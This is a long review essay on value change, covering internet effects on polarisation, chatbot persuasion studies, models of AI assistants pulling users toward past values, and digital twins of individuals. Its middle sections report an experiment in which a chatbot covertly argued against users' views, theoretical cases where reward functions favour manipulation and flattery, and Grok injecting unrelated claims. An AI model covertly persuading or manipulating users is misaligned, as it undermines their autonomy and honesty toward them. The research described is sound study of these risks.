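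The direct test would compare how fast values changed before and after people got internet access, in places that got it at different times. Few if any studies have done this. It requires at least two surveys from before the internet arrived and two from after, all with the same questions, and many countries joined the World Values Survey too late for that.

Values can change faster without any new technology, so comparing decades would not be enough to show that the internet sped up the change. If a new view spreads from person to person, it usually spreads slowly while few people hold it and faster once many do. Suppose 5 percent of people accept some practice, and the odds of acceptance multiply by 3.4 every decade. Over four decades, acceptance rises from 5 percent to 15, 38, 67 and 88 percent. The pace increases from 10 points per decade to 29, then drops.

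Opinion could also move quickly before the internet. In the 1980s, birth cohorts in Western Europe moved towards postmaterialism by more than 30 points per decade, probably in large part because inflation fell. If that had happened in the 2010s, many people would have attributed it to social media.

The divergence between countries reported by Jackson and Medvedev had slowed by the 2010s, when internet use was spreading around the world. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the internet made values change faster, because values can change faster in every country without the countries moving further apart. If acceptance of divorce rises from 20 to 30 percent in one country and from 40 to 50 percent in another over one decade, then to 50 and 70 percent over the next, the pace has doubled in both countries but the gap between them is still 20 points. The internet could also have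 pushed countries apart while something else, such as economic growth in poorer countries, brought them together.

### Is the internet pulling groups apart?

Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017), in *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization*, combined eight measures of polarisation among American adults into an index. The study covered 1996 to 2016, according to Brown University (2017). Polarisation grew more among people over 65 than among those aged 18 to 39, on the index and on seven of the eight measures, although older people were less likely to be online. If internet use drove people apart, the younger group should have polarised more. Boxell and colleagues estimated that the internet explained only a small share of the growth.

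Gentzkow's *Is social media to blame?* lists some ways the internet could still matter. It might polarise the young while something else polarises the old. Young people might pass their hostility on to older relatives. Or television might pick up stories from social media and show them to people who never go online.

The over-65s of 2016 were also largely different people from those of 1996, so cohort replacement could have made the group more polarised without anyone's views changing. This weakens the comparison, but it doesn't support the claim that internet use was the main cause.

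In *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026) tracked polarization over time. They used 14 questions from American election surveys, on topics such as abortion, health insurance and racial inequality. For each survey year, a computer program sorted respondents into two groups so that answers within each group were as similar as possible. The researchers then measured the distance between the groups' average answers on a scale from 0 (full agreement) to 1 (opposite extremes).

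The distance was about the same in 2008 as in 1988, although millions of Americans had gone online in between. It then grew until 2020 and shrank slightly by 2024. Over the whole period it rose from 0.22 to 0.36. The spread of smartphones and social media could explain the growth after 2008, but so could the financial crisis and the political fights over Barack Obama's presidency. The slight fall after 2020 is harder to explain by social media, because Americans kept using it.

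Most of the widening came from the left-leaning group, whose average answer moved left by about 0.05 per decade, while the right-leaning group's moved right by less than 0.01. On half of the questions, both groups moved in the same direction, and the gap grew because one moved faster. The program formed new groups from each survey, so their members were not the same people throughout. Still, the result shows that groups can grow apart without either turning against the other's views.

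Other countries have the internet too, so they provide a further test. *In-Party Love, Out-Party Hate, and Affective Polarization in Twelve Established Democracies* (Ferreira da Silva, 2025) reports that earlier studies found no other democracy where affective polarisation had grown as much as in the United States. Young and colleagues compared 57 countries between 1999 and 2018, and the two groups were no further apart in countries where more people used the internet. Countries differ in so many ways that a comparison like this could easily miss a moderate effect. Still, the combined evidence makes it unlikely that the internet is the main cause of American polarisation. The internet may have added to polarisation after 2008, particularly by spreading the kind of hostile posts that the second experiment on X tested.

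### People who grew up online

All the experiments on social media share a blind spot. By 2020, a 20-year-old who had joined a social network at 12 had been using it for about 400 weeks. In the deactivation experiment, everyone had a history of this kind, and chance decided only who stayed away for an extra five weeks. In simplified form:

outlook of a person who stayed on = other influences + effect of earlier years online + effect of the last five weeks

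outlook of a person who deactivated = other influences + effect of earlier years online

Subtracting one from the other leaves only the effect of the last five weeks. The result would be the same whether the earlier years had no effect or an enormous one. If Inglehart was right that people form their basic values when young and mostly keep them, an effect on values should have occurred in those earlier years. The Facebook experiments also excluded anyone under 18.

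More participants would not help, and even a year-long experiment would add little. When someone deactivates her account, her friends and relatives stay online, and so do journalists, so she still lives in a society that social media may have changed.

Studies of the internet's arrival can avoid part of this problem. Guriev and colleagues found that 3G lowered confidence in government less among younger people than among older people, which seems to contradict the idea that young people are the easiest to influence. But their study measured how people reacted to 3G at the time. It didn't measure how a childhood online affects someone's values as an adult.

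To learn how growing up with mobile internet affects people's values, researchers would have to question them decades later, as Durante and colleagues did with Italians who had been under 10 when commercial television reached their town. Children who were 10 when 3G reached their region in 2008 are now about 28. Researchers could compare their answers to Schwartz's questionnaire with those of 28-year-olds from nearby regions that got 3G years later. The difference would show the effect of having mobile internet from age 10 rather than getting it a few years later.

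## Can AI systems shift the values they are meant to follow?

An AI assistant answers one person and adapts to what she says, whereas social media mostly shows people what others have posted. The assistant may also build a model of her values and use it to decide what to recommend, write or buy for her. If its answers gradually change what she cares about, and it then updates the model to reflect that change, it will be following values that it helped to produce.

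### How persuasive are chatbots?

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. The participants then discussed it by text with an AI system or a human for about 14 minutes and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses. The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

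The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much they wrote. They averaged 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. An AI system held to human length and speed made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

Most of the effect had faded when 2,782 participants rated the proposals again five to ten months later. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. This is closer to the settled dispositions model than to active updating, although about a seventh of the AI systems' effect lasted. In another experiment, participants could give away part of a £1 bonus. Talking to an AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence and talking to a professional canvasser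 by 7 pence, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

People in these experiments had agreed to discuss a particular topic, but Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one and gave it to 3,160 American voters, who had four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation, without telling users it was doing this. Everyone else used an ordinary chatbot, and some had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

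Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no version of one question, the shift was 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

The covert chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income and did so in only 3.4 percent of conversations. Forty percent of the group never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to create more openings. When the subject did come up, the chatbot typically wrote about 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

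Timing partly explains the gap between 1 point and 21. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation straight afterwards, whereas a user might have seen the last covert argument weeks before the survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening within the previous 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, about three times the overall figure. These people were not a random group, and the effect was still less than a third of the open conversation's.

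Like the social media experiments, these studies measured opinions and behaviour, not values. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, so the results may not apply to firmer opinions, let alone to values. People who change their minds because of the number of claims they read have probably changed their beliefs about a policy rather than what they want from life.

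An AI system can also influence people without debating them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which writing with the help of an opinionated language model shifted people's own views on policy issues.

### A pull towards past values

In the persuasion experiments, chatbots argued for a position that the researchers assigned. An assistant that follows a value model might instead reinforce what its user already thinks. Suppose Maria's assistant has learned that she cares deeply about tradition, so it suggests church events and bases its advice on family custom. If her priorities begin to shift, its suggestions and advice may pull her back toward tradition.

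Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, built a mathematical model of this process. It has three main quantities, each of which can be treated as a single number:

- V is what the user values now.
- M is the assistant's value model of the user.
- E, the "environment", is the set of values that would serve the user best in present conditions.

At each step, the assistant and the user both adjust:

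new M = M + λ × (V − M)

new V = V + α × (M − V) + w × (E − V)

The assistant's learning rate is λ (lambda), and the user's rate of learning from experience is w. The strength of the assistant's influence on the user is α (alpha). The paper calls α "alignment strength", but it doesn't measure how well the assistant serves her. This calculation leaves out random noise and the influence of other people, which the full model includes.

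Suppose conditions change steadily, so that E moves by v at every step. Eventually V and M move at the same speed, each a fixed distance behind. For M to move by v, the first formula requires λ × (V − M) to equal v, so:

V − M = v/λ

The user also has to move by v at each step, while the assistant pulls her back by α × v/λ. Her learning must make up for both, so w × (E − V) equals v + αv/λ, and:

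E − V = v × (1 + α/λ) / w

This matches the paper's derivation. In an invented example, v is 0.01, w is 0.1, λ is 0.05 and α is 0.1. The assistant's value model then trails the user by 0.2, and the user trails the environment by 0.3. Without the assistant, α would be 0 and she would trail the environment by 0.1. If the assistant learned ten times faster, with λ at 0.5, she would trail it by 0.12, because the assistant's model of her values would be nearly up to date.

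The distance between the user's values and her assistant's, v/λ, doesn't depend on α, which measures how strongly the assistant holds her back. An assistant that holds her back strongly matches her values as closely as one that hardly affects her, so she has no reason to distrust it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap".

In the basic model, the assistant's steady pull leaves her values 30 steps behind the environment instead of 10, but they still change as fast as they would have without the assistant.

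The pace does fall if the environment depends on what people value. In an extension of the model, institutions partly follow the population's average values, so people who lag behind also hold their institutions back:

pace of change = outside drift ÷ [1 + (k/w) × (1 + α/λ)]

Here k is how quickly institutions respond to the population. If k is 0.05 and the other numbers stay the same, values change by 0.0067 per step without assistants and 0.004 with them, a 40 percent reduction. The paper calls this "double stagnation".

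Tomašev and colleagues also ran simulations, by default with 1,000 users and 60 dimensions of value. The stronger the assistants' pull, the further users fell behind. In a smaller run, conditions changed abruptly at step 30. Users with an α of 0.1 recovered quickly, but those with an α of 0.5 were still far behind and relying heavily on their assistants when the run ended at step 150. The paper's proof that the system is stable implies that the effect of a single shock eventually dies away, although the paper describes these users as trapped.

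### Does every situation have a best set of values?

The model scores people by how close V is to E, which assumes that some values suit the times best. That is reasonable for a farmer deciding whether to keep her grandmother's sowing dates in a changing climate, but not for Rwanda during the genocide. A man who went on valuing peace there would have counted as badly adapted, and an assistant that pulled him towards his earlier values would have lowered his score.

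Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that societies can change for the worse, for example by eroding human rights, and that attachment to past values may then protect people. This also complicates their proposed remedy, an "adaptive" assistant that would weaken its pull and update its value model faster whenever the user was far from E. The remedy worked in simulations, where the program had access to E, but a real assistant would have to decide what E is. If an American came to accept same-sex marriage in 2018 and rejected it again in 2025, the assistant would have to judge which change was the adaptation.

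The model also leaves out births and deaths. Generational replacement might shorten the delay, since a 16-year-old's assistant has no decades-old record to pull her towards.

The biggest gap is that nobody knows how large α is for real assistants and real values. We can't estimate it from the persuasion experiments, because they didn't test whether a chatbot that agrees with people keeps them from changing.

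### When opinions come back as evidence

In the basic model each user has a separate assistant, but in practice millions of people consult the same few AI systems, which developers train partly on what people write. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this feedback loop could lead to value lock-in, where values stop adapting because institutions or technology hold them in place.

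Suppose a user tells an AI system what she believes, and the system combines her view with those of other users. Later she asks it for advice and treats the answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats her own opinion. She becomes more confident, the system learns from her greater confidence, and the cycle repeats.

Qiu and colleagues analysed this loop in a model where people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Everyone keeps making new observations, which would normally lead them to the truth. Instead, the group becomes certain of a wrong answer if:

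number of users × the AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1

A trust of 1 means giving another's belief as much weight as one's own. With 100 users and a trust of 0.2 in each direction, the product is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, well above the threshold of 1. The result depends on the AI system giving its users more total weight as their number grows. If its trust in each of the 100 users were 0.01, the product would exceed 1 only if users trusted the system more than themselves.

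The theorem also concerns facts, whereas questions about values have no agreed right answer. A similar loop could still make people's values more alike, and make people more certain of them, without giving them any new reasons.

Qiu and colleagues simulated how this might work with opinions by having a language model play 100 people who repeatedly consulted an "authority". The same model played the authority, which based its advice on those people's views. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for young people, the simulated people ended up clustered near one extreme. But they were played by a language model that was instructed how much to trust the authority, so the result is weak evidence about real users.

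The test on real users used WildChat, a year-long record of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT. The researchers picked out concepts related to morality, politics or religion in users' messages and measured how varied they were. If the hypothesis is right, this variety should fall over time, and fall faster after each update that trained the model on newer human data.

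The results were mixed. Variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three updates the researchers could test, though some other measures gave a different result for one of them. Among the most active 1 percent of users, all six estimates of the updates' effect were negative, but only two were statistically significant.

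The range of topics people raise with a chatbot can narrow without their values becoming more alike. Two users who both ask about abortion may hold opposite views, and someone who stops asking about religion may be as devout as ever. An update also changes what a chatbot can do, and so what people use it for. Qiu and colleagues rightly call their evidence preliminary. It gives a reason to run experiments, but it doesn't show that chatbots have made people's values more alike.

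### When training rewards influence

So far, influence has been a side effect of learning from people, but training can also directly reward an AI system for changing what they value. Developers often train a system to maximize its score on a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number based on what people are thought to want. Most methods assume that this rule never changes.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that a person's values stay fixed. In its framework, a "dynamic reward Markov decision process", every action can change both the world and the way a person judges it.

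In one of their invented examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the system loses 100 points for showing him the first one. But seeing it makes him a believer, so the system gains 100 points for each one after that. A system that maximises Bob's total satisfaction, judging each step by what he wants at the time, will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

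Having the system follow a person's original preferences doesn't solve the problem. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him more of them, and will try to restore his belief if he later has doubts. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that follows his original wish will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

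Carroll and colleagues compare eight goals that developers could set, and find a weakness in each.

| What the system maximises | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's satisfaction at each moment | It can pay to make people easier to satisfy |
| Approval by the person's final preferences | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Approval by the person's original preferences | The system can lock those preferences in |
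| Approval by the preferences the person would have had without the system | The system gives up on helping people improve on them, and may still influence people |
| Satisfaction at each moment, without altering how preferences develop | Often the only option left is to do nothing |
| Satisfaction at the next step only | Clickbait pays, and the system can't plan |
| Approval by one "correct" set of preferences | Someone has to choose the set |
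| An outcome no worse than having no system, by every set of preferences the person could come to hold | Again, doing nothing may be the only option |

Developers often train chatbots by having people compare finished answers, which resembles the case in the second row. The raters judge an answer after it has influenced them, so flattery can earn a higher score. Carroll and colleagues suggest this may help explain why chatbots tend to tell people what they want to hear.

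These examples are tiny and the numbers are made up. They show that a sensible-looking goal can reward manipulation, but not how often real systems have learned to manipulate people, or whether those systems could change something as basic as a value.

### Who would decide which influence is acceptable?

Preventing all influence would also rule out good teaching and therapy. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) accept that AI systems will shape people's preferences and propose five constraints on how they do so. A system should avoid setting a person's short-term wants against her deeper commitments and leave her with a life she endorses looking back. It should limit how far it shifts her preferences and avoid adding to the factual errors behind them. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

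The limit on shifting preferences works like a budget:

influence used = sum, over all steps, of the distance between her expected preferences with the system and her expected preferences under a baseline

The sum of the distances across all steps must stay within the budget, and the distance at any one step must stay below a second limit. The baseline might be little or no contact with the system or, in education, a human tutor. By this measure, holding someone back also counts as influence. In the worked example, the assistant keeps its user 0.2 behind where she would otherwise have been, which uses 0.2 of the budget at every step, or 10 over 50 steps.

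The budget would be hard to enforce, because nobody can observe the same person with and without an assistant. A randomised trial could estimate the average difference between users and non-users, but not how far the assistant had shifted any one user's values.

Requiring people to endorse the outcome has a different weakness. Once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, he approves of how he became one. Kanwal and Tran need the other constraints to rule out his case, and they concede that their framework doesn't determine which changes are improvements. Comparing people with a no-intervention baseline, for instance, would protect preferences that already reflect addiction or discrimination.

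Developers are poorly placed to make that judgement alone. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Even well-meant choices could make people's values more uniform. In another extension of the model by Tomašev and colleagues, every assistant partly follows one fixed set of values chosen by its developer. This draws all users towards that set, so different groups become more alike even if they never meet. Giving the decision to a government would raise the same worry, and people would have fewer ways to opt out.

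A more workable approach is to separate requested influence from unrequested influence. If a user asks for help in becoming less attached to money, she has chosen the direction of change beforehand, and her consent counts for more than approval the system produced itself. Unrequested influence needs an outside check. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so independent auditors could give it the same prompts over time and look for a political slant. Such an audit might well have caught their own covert chatbot. It would probably miss an assistant that only reflects each user's past values back to her, because no single answer would look biased.

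## How well can a model capture one person's values?

An assistant that bases its advice on a model of its user's values can be wrong about those values from the start. Developers usually test such a model by having it predict answers the person has given but the model hasn't seen. A wrong prediction may mean that the model is poor, or that the person would have answered differently on another day. Accuracy figures therefore mean little unless we know how often people repeat their own answers.

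### Choosing between kidney patients

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of hypothetical patients and asked who should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including dependent children, years on the waiting list, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add. Each session contained 60 pairs, and people could take part in up to five sessions, on average about two days apart. The results cover 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions over a period of up to two weeks.

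Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the features and patients in a new order so that people wouldn't recognise them. For each of these pairs, the researchers calculated:

response stability = times the person gave their more common answer ÷ times they saw the pair

Someone who saw a pair ten times and chose Patient A eight times would score 0.8. On average, people gave their less common answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. In one of the easier pairs, the first patient would gain 15 years of life and the second only 10, but the other seven features all favored the second. In the hardest pairs, the features were split about evenly between the two patients, and people changed their answers more often. People who considered more features also gave less stable answers.

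A model can predict a person's answers more accurately than that person repeats them. If a woman chooses Patient A with a probability of 0.8 each time she is asked, two of her answers will match only 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but a model that always predicts Patient A will be right 80 percent of the time. How consistently people repeat their own answers is therefore a useful benchmark for a model, but not an upper limit on its accuracy.

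Keswani and colleagues also wanted to know whether people's way of deciding had changed. They fitted a simple statistical model to each person's 60 choices in each session, which estimated how much weight the person gave each feature. Then they had the models from two sessions predict the person's choices for 10,000 random pairs:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

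If the two models agreed on 80 percent of pairs and chance alone would produce 50 percent, model stability would be 0.6. Model stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12. Some of the disagreement is probably estimation error. Sixty choices are few for estimating eight weights, so even someone whose values never changed would get a slightly different model each time.

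The researchers split people at the median on both measures, which produced four groups.

| Responses | Models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | They did the same, but used more features to begin with |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They kept using many features in much the same way |
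| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | The weights they gave to features kept shifting |

Keswani and colleagues found that people who were unstable on both measures were harder to predict than people who were stable on both. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for a neural network trained on each person's own choices and 5 points higher for a language model trained on everyone's choices together, although the language model made more errors in every group. Part of this gap is unavoidable, since no model can predict when an inconsistent person will pick Patient B. But in three of four tests, models trained on one session also became less accurate for people unstable on both measures as those people answered more questions. Purely random answers would not produce that pattern, so these people's choices were probably drifting as well.

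The participants were laypeople making hypothetical decisions, and two weeks is a short time. Their choices also express preferences rather than values.

### A change of mind or a lapse of attention?

Suppose a participant weighs children, waiting time and criminal record in the first session, but by the fourth she picks whoever would gain the most years of life. She may have decided on reflection that years of life matter most, or she may be tired and want a quick rule. Both explanations predict the same choices, so researchers can't tell them apart from the choices alone.

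When a person's choices change, a system should follow her if she has really changed her mind and disregard the change if it is noise. Existing training methods tend to assume one or the other. Some give recent choices more weight, which suits a real change of mind, while others treat inconsistent choices as noise.

People also compromise their values temporarily. In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) describe an employee who values honesty but withholds information from a client during negotiations because her manager tells her to. An AI assistant that learned only from her behaviour might infer that she no longer values honesty.

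Repeating questions helps separate noise from change. Contradictions within one session are probably noise, since people have hardly had time to change their outlook. If people contradict themselves on 15 percent of repeated pairs within a session and 25 percent across sessions, the extra 10 points suggest a shift that lasts longer than a lapse of attention. Further sessions can show whether they return to their earlier answers. In long panels, fluctuation and measurement error account for over four times as much variation as lasting change, so a system should usually wait for more choices before treating an unusual one as a change in values.

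Asking how strongly people feel is another simple check. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people compare pairs of chatbot answers and repeat the task three days later. They preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time. The figure was 74 percent when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59 percent when they had called it "slightly better". These figures come from only 75 comparisons.

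People sometimes have no stable preference for a model to capture. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined cases in which a person had scored the same chatbot answer differently on different occasions. It classed 57 percent of them as "non-attitudes", because the content gave people no basis for a firm view, as when a chatbot answers "Hello" with a greeting. Another 32 percent were "constructed preferences", where people could reasonably judge by more than one standard. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points once and 54 another time.

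Repeating the questions can't show whether a lasting shift is considered, because people can also stay bored for several sessions. Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend collecting reasons as well as choices. Reasons also need checking, because when participants rated how much each feature had influenced them, the ratings matched their choices least well among the people with the most stable answers. These people said many features mattered but used only a few, although the difference between groups was only borderline significant.

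A system can also show a person its estimate of her values and let her object. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) built a chatbot that does this, inferring people's values from casual conversation and showing them the evidence.

### Imitating a particular person

A "digital twin" is a language model that uses information about a person to answer questions as they would. In the best-known early attempt, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer questioned 1,052 Americans about their lives for about two hours each. In the original version, the twins reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey 85 percent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later, according to *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025). The current version repeats the test with a newer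 model, Claude Opus 5.5.

| Method of predicting a person's answers | Answers matched (percent) |
|---|---|
| Give everyone the sample's most common answer | 59.3 |
| Twin that knows only demographic facts, such as age and race | 60.4 |
| Twin that has read the interview | 69.4 |
| Twin that has read the interview and the person's other survey answers | 72.8 |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5 |

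Dividing a twin's accuracy by people's own consistency makes it look better than it is. By that measure, giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75 percent (59.3 ÷ 79.5), though it involves no knowledge of the individual. A more informative measure is:

share of the gap closed = (twin's accuracy − most common answer) ÷ (person's own consistency − most common answer)

The demographic twin closes 5 percent of the gap, the interview twin 50 percent, and the twin with both sources 67 percent. These shares are slightly too high, because a perfect model could do better than people's own retest.

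In the interviews, people directly stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring it for another four in ten. Twins did much worse at predicting what people would do with real money. Park and colleagues had participants play five economic games, such as dividing a sum with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twin with both sources was off by 0.29 on average, while always predicting the average choice was off by 0.28. People's own choices differed by only 0.21 two weeks later. What people tell an interviewer about themselves seems to predict their other survey answers better than it predicts their behaviour.

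Toubia and colleagues built digital twins of 2,058 Americans from their answers to several hundred questions. The twins predicted people's answers on new tasks with 72 percent accuracy, compared with 82 percent when people repeated the tasks themselves and 59 percent for random guessing. This measure gives partial credit for near misses, so the percentages aren't comparable with those in the table.

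In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on topics such as privacy, politics and hiring. The twins were 74.8 percent accurate, compared with 74.6 percent for a model given only demographic facts and 73.4 percent for one given no information about the person. The 82 percent consistency from the earlier tasks is only a rough benchmark for these new questions, but it suggests there was room to do better.

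More information about each person did help the twins tell people apart. The twins' answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with people's answers, compared with 0.15 for the demographic model. For example, two women of similar background might rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. If the demographic model predicts 3 for both and the twins predict 3 and 5, both methods are off by one point for each woman, but only the twins' predictions show which woman feels less in control.

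Park and colleagues probably got better results partly because of the questions they used. Their most accurate twins predicted some survey answers from others, whereas Peng and colleagues tested many unfamiliar situations. Newer models alone may not close the gap. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) ran several newer models on Toubia and colleagues' tasks and got accuracies of 68 to 72 percent, well below people's own 82 percent.

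Twins also represent change poorly. Zhang and Ma used a survey that followed people through the COVID-19 pandemic, and gave the twins the date or a description of what was happening at the time. This changed accuracy by half a percentage point or less for three of the four models. *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (2026) reports that language models usually get the direction of a psychological shift right but understate how much a person varies over time.

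In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), models answered related questions more consistently than the people they imitated. Given the full interview, their predictions of whether a particular person would be consistent were right 51 percent of the time, which is about chance. A model imitating someone may therefore make that person's views seem more settled than they are.

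### Describing values instead of imitating answers

A written description of a person's values has the advantage that she can read and correct it. For Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, one language model read some of a person's ratings, for example of whether a chatbot's reply was toxic, and wrote a short "value profile". A second model used the profile to predict the person's other ratings. The researchers measured how much of the useful information survived:

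information kept = improvement in prediction from the profile ÷ improvement from the original ratings

If the original ratings reduce the prediction error from 1.00 to 0.90 and the profile reduces it to 0.93, the profile has kept 70 percent of that reduction. In the four large datasets, profiles kept more than 70 percent. They also predicted ratings better than demographic facts did, except for political opinions, where party affiliation was especially informative.

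These percentages compare a profile with the ratings it was based on, not with how consistently people would rate the same items again. A profile could therefore keep 70 percent of the information in a person's ratings even if those ratings contained very little. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) suggests that examples of a person's own judgements sometimes add only a little. Its models correctly predicted a person's ratings of harmlessness 50 percent of the time when given eight of that person's judgements, and 46 percent of the time when given someone else's.

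Another approach is to measure values directly. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, used answers to Schwartz's questionnaire from 959 Americans and selected 152 contrasting profiles. When a user asks for advice, a language model rates how relevant each of 19 values is to the question, as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system then calculates:

priority = the value's importance to the user × its relevance to the question

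Suppose Maria asks whether to skip a family celebration for an adventurous trip. The system calculates each value's priority by multiplying her centred score for it by its relevance to the question. Tradition gets 1.0 (+1.0 × 1), benevolence 0.4 (+0.8 × 0.5) and stimulation −0.6 (−0.6 × 1). The system then prompts the chatbot to base its advice on tradition and benevolence and to give stimulation less weight. Advice produced this way matched users' profiles better than advice from a chatbot given the whole profile or only demographic facts.

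Poole and Jahanbakhsh say they aren't trying to predict people's choices. Their test shows that the advice expresses the values Maria reported, not that she would agree with it or act on it. The advice also can't be more reliable than her questionnaire answers, and Schwartz's retests showed that such answers shift somewhat within weeks.

### Which self should the model follow?

If Maria's values really have changed, accurate measurement doesn't settle which values her assistant should follow. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that people should take their past, present and future values into account when they make a decision. In simplified form:

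value of an option = past weight × past rating + present weight × present rating + future weight × future rating

Suppose Maria, now 45, has to choose whether to stay near her family and church or take a job abroad. This table shows how much she would value each option, on a scale from 0 to 10, at three ages.

| | Weight | Stay | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria at 25 | 0.2 | 9 | 2 |
| Maria at 45 | 0.5 | 5 | 6 |
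| Maria at 65 | 0.3 | 5 | 9 |
| Weighted sum | | 5.8 | 6.1 |

With these weights she should move. If the weights were 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, staying would score 6.6 and moving 5.0. Pettigrew doesn't think rationality requires one particular set of weights. An assistant that follows only its user's latest values gives the present a weight of 1, and one that follows her original preferences gives the past a weight of 1. Developers who build either assistant have chosen a set of weights, whether or not they meant to.

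Maria's ratings at different ages may not share a scale. At 25, she might have used the whole range from 0 to 10, while at 65 she might keep to the middle even when she feels just as strongly. The sum would then favour her younger self merely because of how she answers questions. Centring her scores would correct for a difference in their average, but not in their spread. Pettigrew argues that values can be compared across a lifetime, but an assistant would still need a practical way to do it.

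In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some decisions, people can't know in advance how they would rate the outcomes. Someone who has never had a child can't know what having her own will be like, so she can't work out how good parenthood would be for her. Becoming a parent may also change what she cares about, so if she judges it by her present values, she may be relying on values she is about to lose. Paul suggests that she instead ask herself whether she wants to find out what that life is like and who she would become.

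Critics, including Pettigrew, reply that she can treat this like any other uncertainty. If she thinks there is a 70 percent chance that she would rate parenthood 9 and a 30 percent chance that she would rate it 3, its expected rating is 7.2. She can base the probabilities on what parents report. Studies can also show how often such an experience changes people. Keskintürk, for example, found that becoming a parent had little effect on average political attitudes.

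This reply makes a decision possible, but the probabilities describe other people. A digital twin has the same problem, because all its data about her comes from before she has a child. She could use it to learn how parents with similar values felt afterwards and how much they differed, but not which of them she would resemble.

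## Is a group's value model easier to specify than an individual's?

Since Maria is so hard to predict, a developer might model what her whole country cares about instead. The evidence suggests that a group's value model is easier to estimate from people's answers and easier to keep up to date. It is harder to define, because the developer has to decide how to combine the values of people who disagree.

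### Estimating a group and estimating a person

In the long panels that Edelmann and colleagues analysed, a typical survey item might have 63 percent of its variance in stable differences between people, 31 percent in fluctuation and measurement error, and 6 percent in lasting change. Set the change aside, and suppose the scale gives the other two parts variances of 63 and 31. If a developer surveys 1,000 people at random, once each, their average will be very close to the population's true average:

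error of the average = (63 + 31) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.1

Errors here are average squared distances from the true value, so 0.1 means that the average is typically off by about 0.3 points. If the developer uses that average as a guess at Maria's own score, the error is 63, or about 8 points, because people differ that much from one another. Surveying a million people would not reduce it. A single answer from Maria has an error of 31, and combining it with the average does better still:

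estimate for Maria = w × average of her answers + (1 − w) × group average

w = 63 ÷ (63 + 31/n)

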